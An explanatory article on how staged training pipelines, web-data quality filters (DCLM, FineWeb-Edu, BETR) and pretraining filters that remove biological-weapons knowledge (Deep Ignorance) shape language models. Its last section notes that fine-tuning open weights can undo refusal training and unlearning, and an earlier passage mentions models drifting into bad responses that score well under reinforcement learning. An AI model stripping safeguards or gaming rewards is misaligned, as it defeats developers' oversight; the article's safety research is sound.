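# Machine-learning pipelines beyond a fixed dataset: how data filtering, fine-tuning and updating shape model behaviour

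## From one fixed dataset to training in stages

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the function does well on examples. Chatbots and coding agents use language models, which take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assign a probability to every token that could come next.

The mathematical theory of when training works predates today's models and describes a simpler procedure than the one that now produces them. In the theory, an algorithm fits a model once to a given dataset, and the model is then applied to new data of the same kind. Developers in 2026 choose and rewrite their data, often with the help of other models. They train the same weights several times for different purposes, and some continue training after the public has begun to use the model. Each run of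 training with its own data and goal is a *training stage*. The whole sequence, from raw data to the last update, is the *pipeline*.

### The classical set-up

Statistical learning theory began in Russia in the 1960s and became popular in the 1990s (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008, *Statistical Learning Theory*). *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the theory with the example of a buyer at a market stall who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango is good. The buyer has a record of mangoes tasted earlier. Each mango is a pair (x, y), where x is its colour and softness and y is whether it is good. The central assumption is that all the mangoes, tasted or not, are independent draws from the same unknown probability distribution.

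A *loss* measures how wrong a prediction is. In the simplest case it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The buyer cares about the *true risk* R(h) of a rule h, its average loss over the whole distribution, which here is the probability of a mistake on a new mango. The distribution is unknown, so the buyer can't compute the true risk, but can compute the *empirical risk* R̂(h), the share of mistakes on the mangoes in the record. *Empirical risk minimisation* is the obvious strategy of fixing a set H of candidate rules and picking the one with the lowest empirical risk.

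Suppose every rule in H calls a mango good if its colour lies between two thresholds and its softness between two others, and each threshold can take 32 values. That makes 32⁴ combinations, a little over a million. The algorithm tries them all and keeps the one with the best score, but with so many rules, that score may be partly due to luck.

To see how much luck there can be, start with a single rule, chosen before anybody tasted anything. Its empirical risk is an average of n independent zeros and ones, and such averages settle close to their expected value quickly. Hoeffding's inequality makes this exact: the probability that R̂(h) and R(h) differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). For a rule picked after looking at the data this no longer holds, and the standard remedy is rather crude. Add up the probability of a misleading result over every rule in H, which gives at most 2|H|·exp(−2nε²).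 Set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H then satisfies

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

which is the form that IISc's *Lecture-09*, teaching notes from the Indian Institute of Science, gives with a proof. The left-hand side is the *generalisation gap*, the amount by which a rule does worse on new data than on its training data.

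With n = 10,000 tasted mangoes, |H| = 1,000,000 rules and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.8 and ln(2/δ) is 3.7. Their sum, 17.5, divided by 20,000 is 0.000875, and the square root of that is 0.0296. The gap is therefore at most about 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, so a rule that misjudges 4% of the tasted mangoes will misjudge no more than about 7% of mangoes in general. Increasing the number of rules from a million to a trillion raises this limit to only 4 points, because it depends on the logarithm of |H|. Halving the limit takes four times as many mangoes.

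In practice, people rely less on this bound than on a *test set*, a batch of examples from the same source that they keep out of training. The final rule was chosen without using those examples, so the single-rule calculation applies, and 10,000 of them are enough to estimate the true risk to within 1.4 percentage points.

The finite-class bound applies to neural networks but is too loose to be useful. Lecture notes from UMass point out that d parameters stored as 64-bit numbers allow at most 2^(64d) different functions, so the class is finite. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives results for an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 training images. With those figures, the formula gives a maximum gap of about 2,700 percentage points, even though an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The actual gap was between 11 and 14 points, depending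 on the training method. Researchers still argue about why such networks do so well. Sterkenburg and colleagues remark that the bound also makes the substantial assumption that old and new data share a distribution, but that this assumption is not at issue in the debate. In a modern pipeline, the assumption of a shared distribution is very much in question.

### Five assumptions

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf list the conventions of the standard setting. The distribution can be anything, labels can be noisy, the learner does not know the distribution, examples are independent, and the distribution stays the same over time. *Ensuring Learning Guarantees on Concept Drift Detection with Statistical Learning Theory* (2020) treats the first three as unproblematic, since they describe most real situations. That leaves independence and a fixed distribution as the ones that can fail. For training pipelines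 it helps to break these two down further, and to add some things that the classical picture takes for granted:

1. Nobody selects the data.
2. The data do not depend on the model.
3. There is one objective.
4. Training starts from a state that carries no earlier learning.
5. Learning ends before use.

These do different amounts of work in the mathematics, and it is worth knowing what breaks when each one fails.

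Selection is common even outside AI laboratories. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of drug discovery, where laboratory tests are so expensive that chemists run them only on carefully chosen compounds. The labelled compounds are then a poor sample of compounds in general. If a fixed filter keeps or drops each example separately, the remaining examples are still independent draws, but from a different distribution, and the inequality holds for that distribution. It no longer covers the data on which people will use the model. Removing duplicates also undermines independence, because whether one document stays depends on which others are in the dataset.

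Dependence on the model is a more serious problem. If the buyer purchases only mangoes that the current rule approves, he never tastes the rejected ones. When the rule is too strict, collecting more data this way will not reveal it. The calculation above required examples that were independent of the rule being tested.

When a model is trained on several objectives, each loss has its own risk and its own generalization gap. A good bound for predicting web text gives no information about how often the model, after further training, will give false answers that please users.

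The inequality holds wherever the search through H began, because it covers every rule in H at once. But the habit of explaining a model's behaviour by looking at its dataset relies on a blank starting point. If earlier training on trillions of tokens has already shaped the weights, the latest dataset accounts for only part of the behaviour, and the bound does not cover behaviour outside that dataset's distribution.

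The last assumption is that "risk" refers to one finished rule. Once a company trains on its users' reactions, every update produces a different rule and users react to the new one, so there is no single true risk to estimate.

The theorem is still true. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* acknowledges that the theory only relates performance on a sample to performance on the distribution the sample came from, and doesn't address extrapolation to other conditions.

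### Training as a recursion

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, offer a compact definition of what replaces the single run. A training sequence is a list of phases S = {Dᵢ, Jᵢ}, with i running from 0 to N. Each phase has a dataset Dᵢ and an objective Jᵢ, and its parameters θᵢ start from whatever the phases before it left behind. As a recursion:

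θᵢ₊₁ = Train(θᵢ, Dᵢ, Jᵢ)

Here θ₀ is a set of random numbers, and the weights after phase N are the finished model. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at any point. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on six open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes development in the same way, as a sequence of stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. The classical set-up is the special case N = 0, with an unaltered dataset.

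Dᵢ is often written by a model, although the notation makes it look independent of any model. The writer may be an unrelated model, an older checkpoint, or θᵢ itself, so Dᵢ is a function of some set of weights. Models wrote about 10 trillion tokens of the *K2-Horizon* pretraining text. In reinforcement learning, the data depends even more closely on the weights being trained. The model produces a batch of attempts, training shifts the weights slightly, and the shifted weights produce the next batch, so one reinforcement learning stage is a long chain of very small stages.

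When a model is trained in stages, a habit it learns at one stage can appear in the text it writes, then enter the dataset for the next stage, and from there spread to other models that train on the same text. The classical picture of training on one fixed dataset doesn't include this route.

### What each stage does

*Data curation* means deciding what a model trains on, by collecting data, removing duplicates, weighting sources, rewriting text and filtering. It begins before training and continues during it. A *filter* is a rule or classifier that keeps or drops each document. It might keep a page that explains the tides and drop one that repeats a watch advertisement forty times.

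*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large text collection. For example, training raises the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". In classical terms, x is the preceding text, y is the next token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. Even this stage departs slightly from the classical assumption that examples are independent, because neighbouring examples come from the same document and overlap heavily. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention a similar breach of independence in the overlapping windows of a time series.

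*Mid-training* keeps the next-token objective but uses a smaller, more specialised data mixture, with a large share of mathematics, code, long documents and question-and-answer text. A typical item is a quadratic equation with every step of its solution written out. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that developers use the term differently. The developers of phi-3.5 used it for a phase that added multilingual and long-context data, while those of OLMo 2 used it for a phase that combined a better data mix with a falling learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Some papers call the stage annealing. Liu and colleagues distinguish it from continued pretraining, which typically uses only specialised data, whereas mid-training keeps some general text. They also note that the mid-training set is usually smaller than the pretraining set and larger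 than the set used afterwards.

The model at this point is called the *base model*. It continues text plausibly, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. *Post-training* is the set of stages that turn the base model into an assistant or an agent.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. One example might pair a request to shorten an email with a well-shortened version. Early recipes used about 10,000 such examples, according to Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them synthetic.

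*Preference training* uses pairs of responses, with one in each pair marked as better. For example, a pair might be two poems written in response to a request for one about rain, with a label showing which a person or another model preferred. Some methods train the model directly on the pairs. Others first use the comparisons to train a separate *reward model* to score any response, and then use those scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

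*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains on the model's own attempts and makes those that score well more likely. An item of data can be as small as the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and a program that accepts 408. There is no response to imitate. Each attempt is a *rollout*, and the score can come from a reward model, from a program that checks the answer, or from another language model acting as grader. In the human-feedback version that Lambert sets out, training maximises

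E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward r for response y to prompt x. In the second, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model as it stood when the stage began. KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. The later stage's objective therefore includes the earlier model. Developers give up some reward to preserve earlier learning, because a model trained without this penalty tends to drift into bad responses that score well.

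Almost any of these stages can use *synthetic data* or *distillation*. Synthetic data is any training data that a model wrote or rewrote. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A large model might write 100,000 solutions to programming problems for a small one to imitate. A pipeline can also continue after release, for example when a developer trains the model on users' thumbs-up ratings.

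### How the stages accumulated

Developers added the stages gradually. Pretraining followed by fine-tuning became common from 2018, when ULMFiT appeared. MLOps Community's *Pretraining* credits this text-classification method with introducing the two-step pattern to research. Human feedback followed in 2022 with OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose three steps (SFT, a reward model, RL against it) were the standard recipe around the time ChatGPT appeared. According to Lambert's lecture slides, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), the word "post-training" reached a wide public with GPT-4 in 2023. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* dates mid-training to 2024, but notes that developers did not always use that name. By October 2025, Mo, Shi and colleagues had tabulated such phases for more than fifteen models in *Mid-Training of Large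 Language Models* (2025). RL with checkable answers also arrived in 2024, as a small final step in Tülu 3 that used about 10,000 prompts, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it the main part of training its R1 model in January 2025. In 2026, several developers train specialist models separately and then distil them into one.

The balance between the stages has also shifted. Lambert reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. Pretraining's share falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for post-training and RL rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections and could be well off, but the direction is hard to doubt. It means that most training effort has moved to stages where the model helps produce its own data and the classical assumptions fit worst.

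### Where the assumptions come under test

Documented pipelines and experiments depart from these assumptions, sometimes from more than one at once. Some projects deliberately break the assumption that nobody selects the data. DCLM compared ways of choosing web text, Deep Ignorance and some protein-model projects removed dangerous knowledge from the data before training, and the alignment pretraining experiment changed what the training text contained about AI. The alignment pretraining experiment also bears on the assumption that training starts from an untrained model, because it examines what survives later stages. Experiments on the order of stages deliberately vary the starting point.

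In Gemini, Google's model family, traits passed from teacher to student through fine-tuning data, so the data depended on a model. Researchers traced unwanted behaviour in Olmo, an open family of models, to the preference data, which tests the assumption that training has a single objective. OpenAI's goblins, a verbal habit that a reward spread across models, involve both an extra objective and dependence on model output. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Cursor's coding model, Composer, continued to be trained after release, with updates that drew on what had happened since then.

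## Choosing which web text to train on: DCLM and later quality filters

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of that archive is spam, menus and repeated boilerplate, so developers discard most of it before pretraining begins. Before 2024, it was hard to tell which selection method worked best, because teams compared their datasets using models that also differed in architecture, size and training time.

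Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a contest, *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), in which all entrants use the same pool of web text and the same training recipe, so only their choice of data varies.

### One pool, one recipe

The pool contains 240 trillion tokens in 200 billion documents, all from Common Crawl before 2023. A participant selects a training set from it, trains a standard model with fixed code and settings, and evaluates the model on 53 tests. The five scales range from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion training tokens to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens. Training requires roughly 6 × parameters × tokens floating-point operations (FLOPs), so the largest scale uses about 10²² FLOPs.

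The *Core* score averages 22 of the tests, rescaled so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100. The *MMLU* score is the percentage of correct answers on a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

The contest is only useful if results from small models predict results from large ones. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of choosing data and found that scores at 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 6.9 billion. Scores at 2.8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.98 with those same 6.9-billion-parameter scores. These correlations cover a fairly narrow range of computing budgets.

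### From web page to training text

Li and colleagues also entered their own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, and tested most steps of its construction separately.

*Text extraction* pulls readable text out of a page's HTML. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, which many earlier datasets used. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on text from these files had a Core score of 20.7, compared with 24.1 for text extracted with resiliparse and 24.5 with trafilatura. The team chose resiliparse, which runs eight times faster than trafilatura.

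*Heuristic rules* remove obvious junk. DCLM took them from RefinedWeb, an existing dataset that had scored 36.9 at the 6.9-billion scale, ahead of three other datasets at 34.2 to 35.3. One rule requires at least two common English words such as "the" or "with", another removes pages with too many repeated lines, and a third removes pages that don't look like English. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that the English rule alone leaves 28% of the tokens and the full set of rules leaves 13%.

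*Deduplication* removes copies and near-copies. Two quite different algorithms gave results within 0.2 Core points of each other, so the team picked the one that scales better to very large datasets.

The next step is a model-based *quality filter*, and here the options differed more. Li and colleagues applied seven of them to rule-cleaned text and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each result:

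| Filter added to the rules | Core |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Keep pages that other pages link to (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Remove pages with similar content | 27.1 |
| Classifier on text embeddings | 27.2 |
| Ask a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Keep text that a small model finds predictable | 29.0 |
| Keep text where a small model's likely guesses include the right word | 29.2 |
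| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

Li and colleagues say they could not explore run-to-run variation properly, so the gap between 29.0 and 29.2 means little. The winner, fastText, is also one of the simplest methods. It is a small classifier that takes words and pairs of neighbouring words as input. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them "good" examples and half random pages from the rule-cleaned pool. They then used it to score every document and kept the top 10%.

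The choice of good examples mattered more than the choice among most of these methods. At 6.9 billion parameters, using Wikipedia as the good examples gave a Core score of 35.7, and a mixture of Wikipedia, books and popular web links, similar to what OpenAI used for GPT-3, gave 37.5. The best choice scored 41.0. It combined popular answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses written largely by models, so the filter for human web text depended partly on model output. Human judgements of quality were of limited use for picking training data.

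Loosening the cut-off from the top 10% to the top 15% lowered Core from 41.0 to 39.8, and loosening it to the top 20% lowered Core to 38.7. After all the steps, 3.8 trillion of the original 240 trillion tokens remained, about 1.6%.

Adding Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers to the training mixture helped models trained on weaker web datasets, but it lowered DCLM-Baseline's score from 31.1 to 29.9 at the 1.4-billion-parameter scale. To check whether leaked test questions explained the gains, Li and colleagues deleted passages that overlapped with MMLU and retrained. The score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7. A final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens with some code and mathematics added, reached 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute.

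### How a filter changes the distribution

A filter that judges each document separately has a simple mathematical description. Let p(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the pool, and let s(x) be the probability that the filter keeps it. The distribution of the remaining documents is

q(x) = p(x)·s(x) / Z

where Z is the total of p(x)·s(x) over all documents, in other words the fraction of the pool that survives. With a hard cut-off like DCLM's, s(x) is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

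Suppose a pool of a million documents includes 100,000 in a regional dialect, and a classifier trained on standard English gives these somewhat lower scores. The developer keeps the top-scoring 10% of the pool. If 3% of the dialect documents and 10.8% of the others pass, the filtered data contains 3,000 dialect documents and about 97,000 others, so the dialect's share falls from 10% to 3%. In a training run of 138 billion tokens, with documents of similar length, the model would train on about 4 billion tokens of the dialect instead of 14 billion.

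The filter in this example has no rule about dialect, and the difference in scores need not be large. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the dialect's average only has to be 0.64 standard deviations lower to produce this result. With that gap, the dialect would make up 5.6% of the kept text if the filter kept half the pool, and 1.7% if it kept only 1%. Stricter filters amplify small differences in scores because they select from further along the upper end of the curve.

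The classical guarantee now covers q instead of p. If s(x) > 0 for every document, a developer could in principle restore the old proportions by giving each surviving document a weight of 1/s(x). A hard cut-off sets s(x) = 0 for some documents, and weighting can't recover those. DCLM-Baseline has a gap of this kind. Li and colleagues report that models trained on it do less well at code and mathematics, which they attribute to their own focus on language understanding.

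One might expect q to resemble the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, showed why it often doesn't. An ideal classifier ranks documents by the ratio

r(x) = p_good(x) / p_pool(x)

A document gets a high score if it is common among the good examples and rare in the pool. A good page of a very common type can therefore score lower than a page of a rarer type. The filter keeps every document whose score r(x) is above a threshold, and the kept documents have the same relative proportions as on the web.

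They tested this by training 350-million-parameter models on more and more strictly filtered text. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter. For most sets of good examples, though, the models' ability to predict those examples improved and then declined. With two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text were worse at this than a model trained on unfiltered text. When a set of good examples was large enough to train on directly, training on the filtered web text could work better. Nait Saada and colleagues also divided one set of good examples into ten groups by classifier score. Only the groups least like ordinary web text, which were also the most similar to the science test, kept getting easier to predict as the filter became stricter. These results suggest that a classifier filter works mainly by removing bad text.

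### FineWeb-Edu and the meaning of quality

The DCLM team chose good examples by their source and compared the candidates using benchmarks. FineWeb-Edu, another public dataset from 2024, used a language model to identify educational pages and a small classifier to extend that labelling to the whole FineWeb collection. FineWeb-Edu contains 1.3 trillion tokens, compared with FineWeb's 15 trillion.

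Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models for 280 billion tokens on each dataset. The DCLM-Baseline model scored 48.9 on Core and 50.8 on MMLU, compared with 41.9 and 37.3 for the FineWeb-Edu model. The two pipelines differ in more than the classifier, and DCLM's designers ran the comparison with their own recipe and tests, so this large difference doesn't show that training a classifier on instruction examples generally works better than training it on a model's labels.

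*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduced BETR, a method that ranks web pages by their similarity to practice questions from chosen benchmarks. Models trained on pages it selected from DCLM's pool needed 55% of the compute to match DCLM-Baseline on ten standard benchmarks, but targeting those ten lowered performance on 39 others. A second version, which targeted the 39, scored almost the same as DCLM-Baseline on both groups, yet the two filters shared only 32% of their top documents. Two rather different selections of web pages can apparently be equally good, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that quality is a fixed property of a page.

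### How strict should a filter be?

DCLM's 10% cut-off was the best of three at one scale. A small training run can use only a small part of the web, so it makes sense to train on the very best text, while a larger run can use more. In the BETR experiments, the best cut-off was the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ FLOPs and the top 30% at 10²³ FLOPs, though 10²³ is beyond the range of the project's scaling runs, which stopped at 6 × 10²¹.

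Another reason to loosen a filter is that strict filtering leaves less text, so large models have to repeat it more often. By a common rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion training tokens. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, so training would have to go through it more than five times. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), which compares strictly filtered, repeated data with larger and weaker datasets, cites an earlier finding that about four passes are possible before returns diminish significantly. At low compute, though, repeating the better text can work better than training on more of the worse text.

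Mohri and colleagues studied filtering when compute is plentiful and data is scarce. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM's pool and made five filtered versions, ranging from one that applied a single rule to one that applied the full DCLM-Baseline procedure, which left 2.1% of the sample. They trained models of up to a billion parameters for as long as training was useful, often with many passes over the data. They measured how well each model predicted text from three cleaner datasets, including FineWeb-Edu.

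At low compute, the unfiltered sample was the worst of the six, but it eventually became the best for models with 330 million parameters or more. That never seemed likely for the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters. The researchers also added web pages with their words in random order. These pages hurt small models, but with enough training they improved the 330-million-parameter model, even when there was several times as much shuffled text as normal text. Shuffled pages still contain related words together, such as "Paris" and "capital" on a page about France.

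They attribute this to model capacity. In a simplified linear model, they proved that unrelated tasks interfere with each other only when the model has too few dimensions to represent them all. Learning the statistics of junk text therefore makes a small network worse at something else, while a large network can store those statistics separately.

The result does not mean that developers should stop filtering now, because the larger the pool, the more training it takes for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text. A billion-parameter model reached the crossover after about one pass through 670 million tokens, but needed roughly ten passes through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that, with the full 240 trillion tokens, the crossover with RefinedWeb's rules would come at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest current pretraining runs, which they put near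 5 × 10²⁶. The exact figure is unreliable because the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in the size of the pool. The experiments also involved no post-training, so they do not show how the junk affects an assistant built on such a model.

A further limit concerns false text. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model will learn the error if it reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough. They checked web pages related to only four exam subjects, and found that pages supporting the right answer were at least ten times as common as pages contradicting it. Developers may also want to remove text that is accurate but dangerous, as in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and in that case a model's ability to absorb everything is not a reason to skip filtering.

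### A theory of when to discard data

In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) derive the exact error of a learner much simpler than a language model. The difference between unusual inputs and wrong labels is central to their analysis.

Each input x is a list of d random numbers from a bell curve. Its true label is +1 or −1, depending on which side of a flat boundary x lies, and the vector w\* perpendicular to that boundary defines it. A *generator* assigns the training labels using its own vector, w_g, and these labels may be wrong. A *pruning oracle* uses a third vector, w_o, to decide which examples to keep. The learner fits a linear classifier to only those examples.

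The analysis then depends on angles. Two boundaries at an angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/π of inputs, so a generator whose boundary is 18 degrees from the true one mislabels 10% of the examples. In the paper, ρ is the cosine of the angle between generator and truth, so ρ = 1 means perfect labels, and ρ\* is the corresponding cosine for the oracle.

The oracle also defines difficulty. Examples close to its boundary are hard, and those far away are easy. It can select on difficulty alone, or it can also drop every example whose label differs from its own. As the number of examples n and the number of dimensions d grow in a fixed ratio, the test error in both cases approaches

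(1/π) · arccos( |m₀| / √ν₀ )

The fraction inside is the cosine of the angle between the learned boundary and the true one. Both m₀ and ν₀ have explicit formulas in terms of the three angles, the selection rule, the ratio d/n and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

When data are abundant, the oracle is nearly perfect and the fraction to keep is fixed, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error if the generator is also nearly perfect, but keeping the easiest is best if the generator is poor. This is geometrically plausible because examples near the boundary give the most information about its exact position, but they are also the ones that a slightly tilted generator gets wrong.

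In simulations, keeping only the hard examples gave lower error than keeping everything when data were abundant and the generator was strong. With few examples or a poor generator, the full dataset gave the lowest error.

Dohmatob and colleagues then tested the idea on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using a trained model as both generator and oracle. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had been trained on 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million.

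They also apply the theory to published results on mathematical reasoning. On the AIME, an American school competition, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 selected examples got 56.7% correct, compared with 53.3% when fine-tuned on the full set of 59,000. Another study found that performance on the hardest AIME questions rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They attribute the difference to the model being a strong generator for typical questions and a weak one for the hardest. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after the results were known, and the datasets differed in origin as well as size.

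The theory applies better to choosing worked solutions for fine-tuning than to filtering Common Crawl. Fine-tuning examples have a question and an answer that can be right or wrong, whereas in web text every token is a label for the ones before it. The learner in the theory also finds its best solution in a single calculation, with no compute limit and no benefit from a second pass over the data. The theory therefore cannot be used to determine how strict a filter should be for a given amount of compute.

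### Filters built by AI agents

The oracle in the theory comes ready-made, but in practice somebody has to build it, and AI agents have begun to do much of that work. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Second Run*, describe how a team from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens. They built their classifiers in a loop of six steps:

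1. A person defines the task, for example recognising pages that are trying to sell something.
2. A strong language model labels a sample of pages, which becomes the evaluation set.
3. An agent studies the errors and improves the instructions for labelling.
4. The strong model labels a larger training set with the improved instructions.
5. A small, cheap classifier learns to reproduce those labels.
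6. The team tests the classifier on the evaluation set and, if necessary, the loop starts again.

In under three months the team built six data pipelines this way, and agents made 36 of the decisions about which model to use. The report describes three versions of the classifiers for advertising, computing and clinical health. All three classifiers became less accurate in the second version, then improved in the third.

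The more basic limitation is in step 2, where the reference labels come from a strong model. The test therefore measures agreement with that model, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. If the strong model mistakes a patient's account of an illness for an advertisement, a classifier that makes the same mistake is scored as correct, and no step in the loop would expose the error.

The team in this project also adjusted its filters in response to problems in the models it trained. Early pilot models generated advertisements, which the team traced to advertisements and poor web pages in the training data, so it filtered these more strictly. Agents searched for the causes of problems and proposed fixes, while people set priorities and approved the changes. After a trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The data,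 training settings and software all changed between runs, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from better filters. DCLM keeps its training recipe fixed to avoid this problem.

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) returns to a fixed training recipe but has an agent choose the data instead of a human participant. Its test, Curation-Bench, mostly covers fine-tuning models on images and text. In the main task, the agent chooses 10,000 of 665,000 examples, sees the trained model's scores on eight benchmarks, and tries again, for ten attempts in total.

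The base model scored 28.8, and training on all 665,000 examples raised the score to 37.1. Random selections of 10,000 examples averaged 31.9, and the two best published selection methods designed for the task reached 33.3 and 33.2. Anthropic's Claude Code, running on Opus 4.7, averaged 33.7 over three sessions, and OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.4, averaged 33.3. In a smaller test closer to DCLM, which involved filtering web images and captions for pretraining, Claude Code scored 0.166 and the best existing filter scored 0.147.

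The agents ran experiments reliably but chose rather unimaginative ones. Only 27% of Claude Code's attempts in the main task used a new type of method. Most of the others adjusted the mix of sources or changed a length limit. Giving it a list of possible strategies raised that share to 43% but did not improve its best score. Requiring it to adapt a published method at every attempt raised the share to 67%, and one session scored 34.9, higher than the published methods scored with 100,000 examples. But the three sessions averaged only 34.0, and the weakest scored 32.6. Requiring it instead to justify each attempt with evidence from earlier results lowered the average to 32.9.

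The winning policy chose examples on which the model made large errors, then dropped those with the largest errors as probable noise. Dohmatob and colleagues recommend something similar when most labels are right, which is to keep the hard examples whose labels can be trusted. The agent had repeated access to the benchmark scores while developing the policy, so some of the policy's lead may be specific to those eight benchmarks. Kang and colleagues' automatic check catches copied test questions, but it cannot detect when a policy selects data that suits the tests without copying them.

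## Removing dangerous knowledge before training: Deep Ignorance and filtered protein models

The filters in DCLM remove text that makes a model worse. The same tools can also remove high-quality text that would make a model dangerous, such as specialist writing relevant to biological weapons.

The problem is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests and withhold answers. People with the weights can skip those checks and train the model further on whatever they like, which adds a training stage that the developer doesn't control.

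Most safeguards suppress knowledge a model already has. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, and *unlearning* methods alter its weights so that it does badly on a chosen topic. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer, can usually undo either, probably because both change how the model uses its knowledge but leave most of that knowledge in the weights. Filtering the pretraining text is meant to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge at all.

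### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of specialist biology, as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge.

The Deep Ignorance models have 6.9 billion parameters. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, then on another 50 billion tokens in an annealing phase. Half of the annealing data was fresh web text, and most of the rest was scientific papers and instruction data. For the filtered models, a little of the data was repeated so that all models were trained on the same number of tokens.

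The filter has two steps. The first checks each document against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 specialist papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the dataset, so 91.58% of pretraining documents need only this text search. On labelled test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but when the test included web pages, more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. In the second step, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents examines the flagged documents and returns those it classifies as harmless to the dataset.

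The *strong filter* skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist flags, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The *weak filter* treats the pretraining text the same way but uses the classifier during annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Even applying both the blocklist and the classifier to all the data added only 0.83% to the training compute.

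### What the filtered models knew

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, so Deep Ignorance introduces two stricter versions. One leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. The other compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing it the options together. Guessing gives 25% on both.

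| Accuracy (%) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy test, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Proxy test, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

The strong filter reduced scores on the second version to chance, with little effect on general ability. On the first version, both filtered models stayed well above chance, either because they had learned some of the biology anyway or because the answer options still contained clues. Differences of a point or two between the filters probably mean little.

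In the same month, Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, losing a third of the model's margin over guessing, with no significant loss on ordinary tests. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of its model's margin when the prompt listed the answer options and all of it when each answer was scored separately, although the two teams used different questions.

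Chen and colleagues also compared six ways of recognising harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on their test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller classifier. When they added Claude as a second check, the filtered model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model with no filtering. The researchers suspect that their model-written test documents differed too much from real pretraining text. A classifier's test score is evidently a poor guide to what a model will learn from the filtered text.

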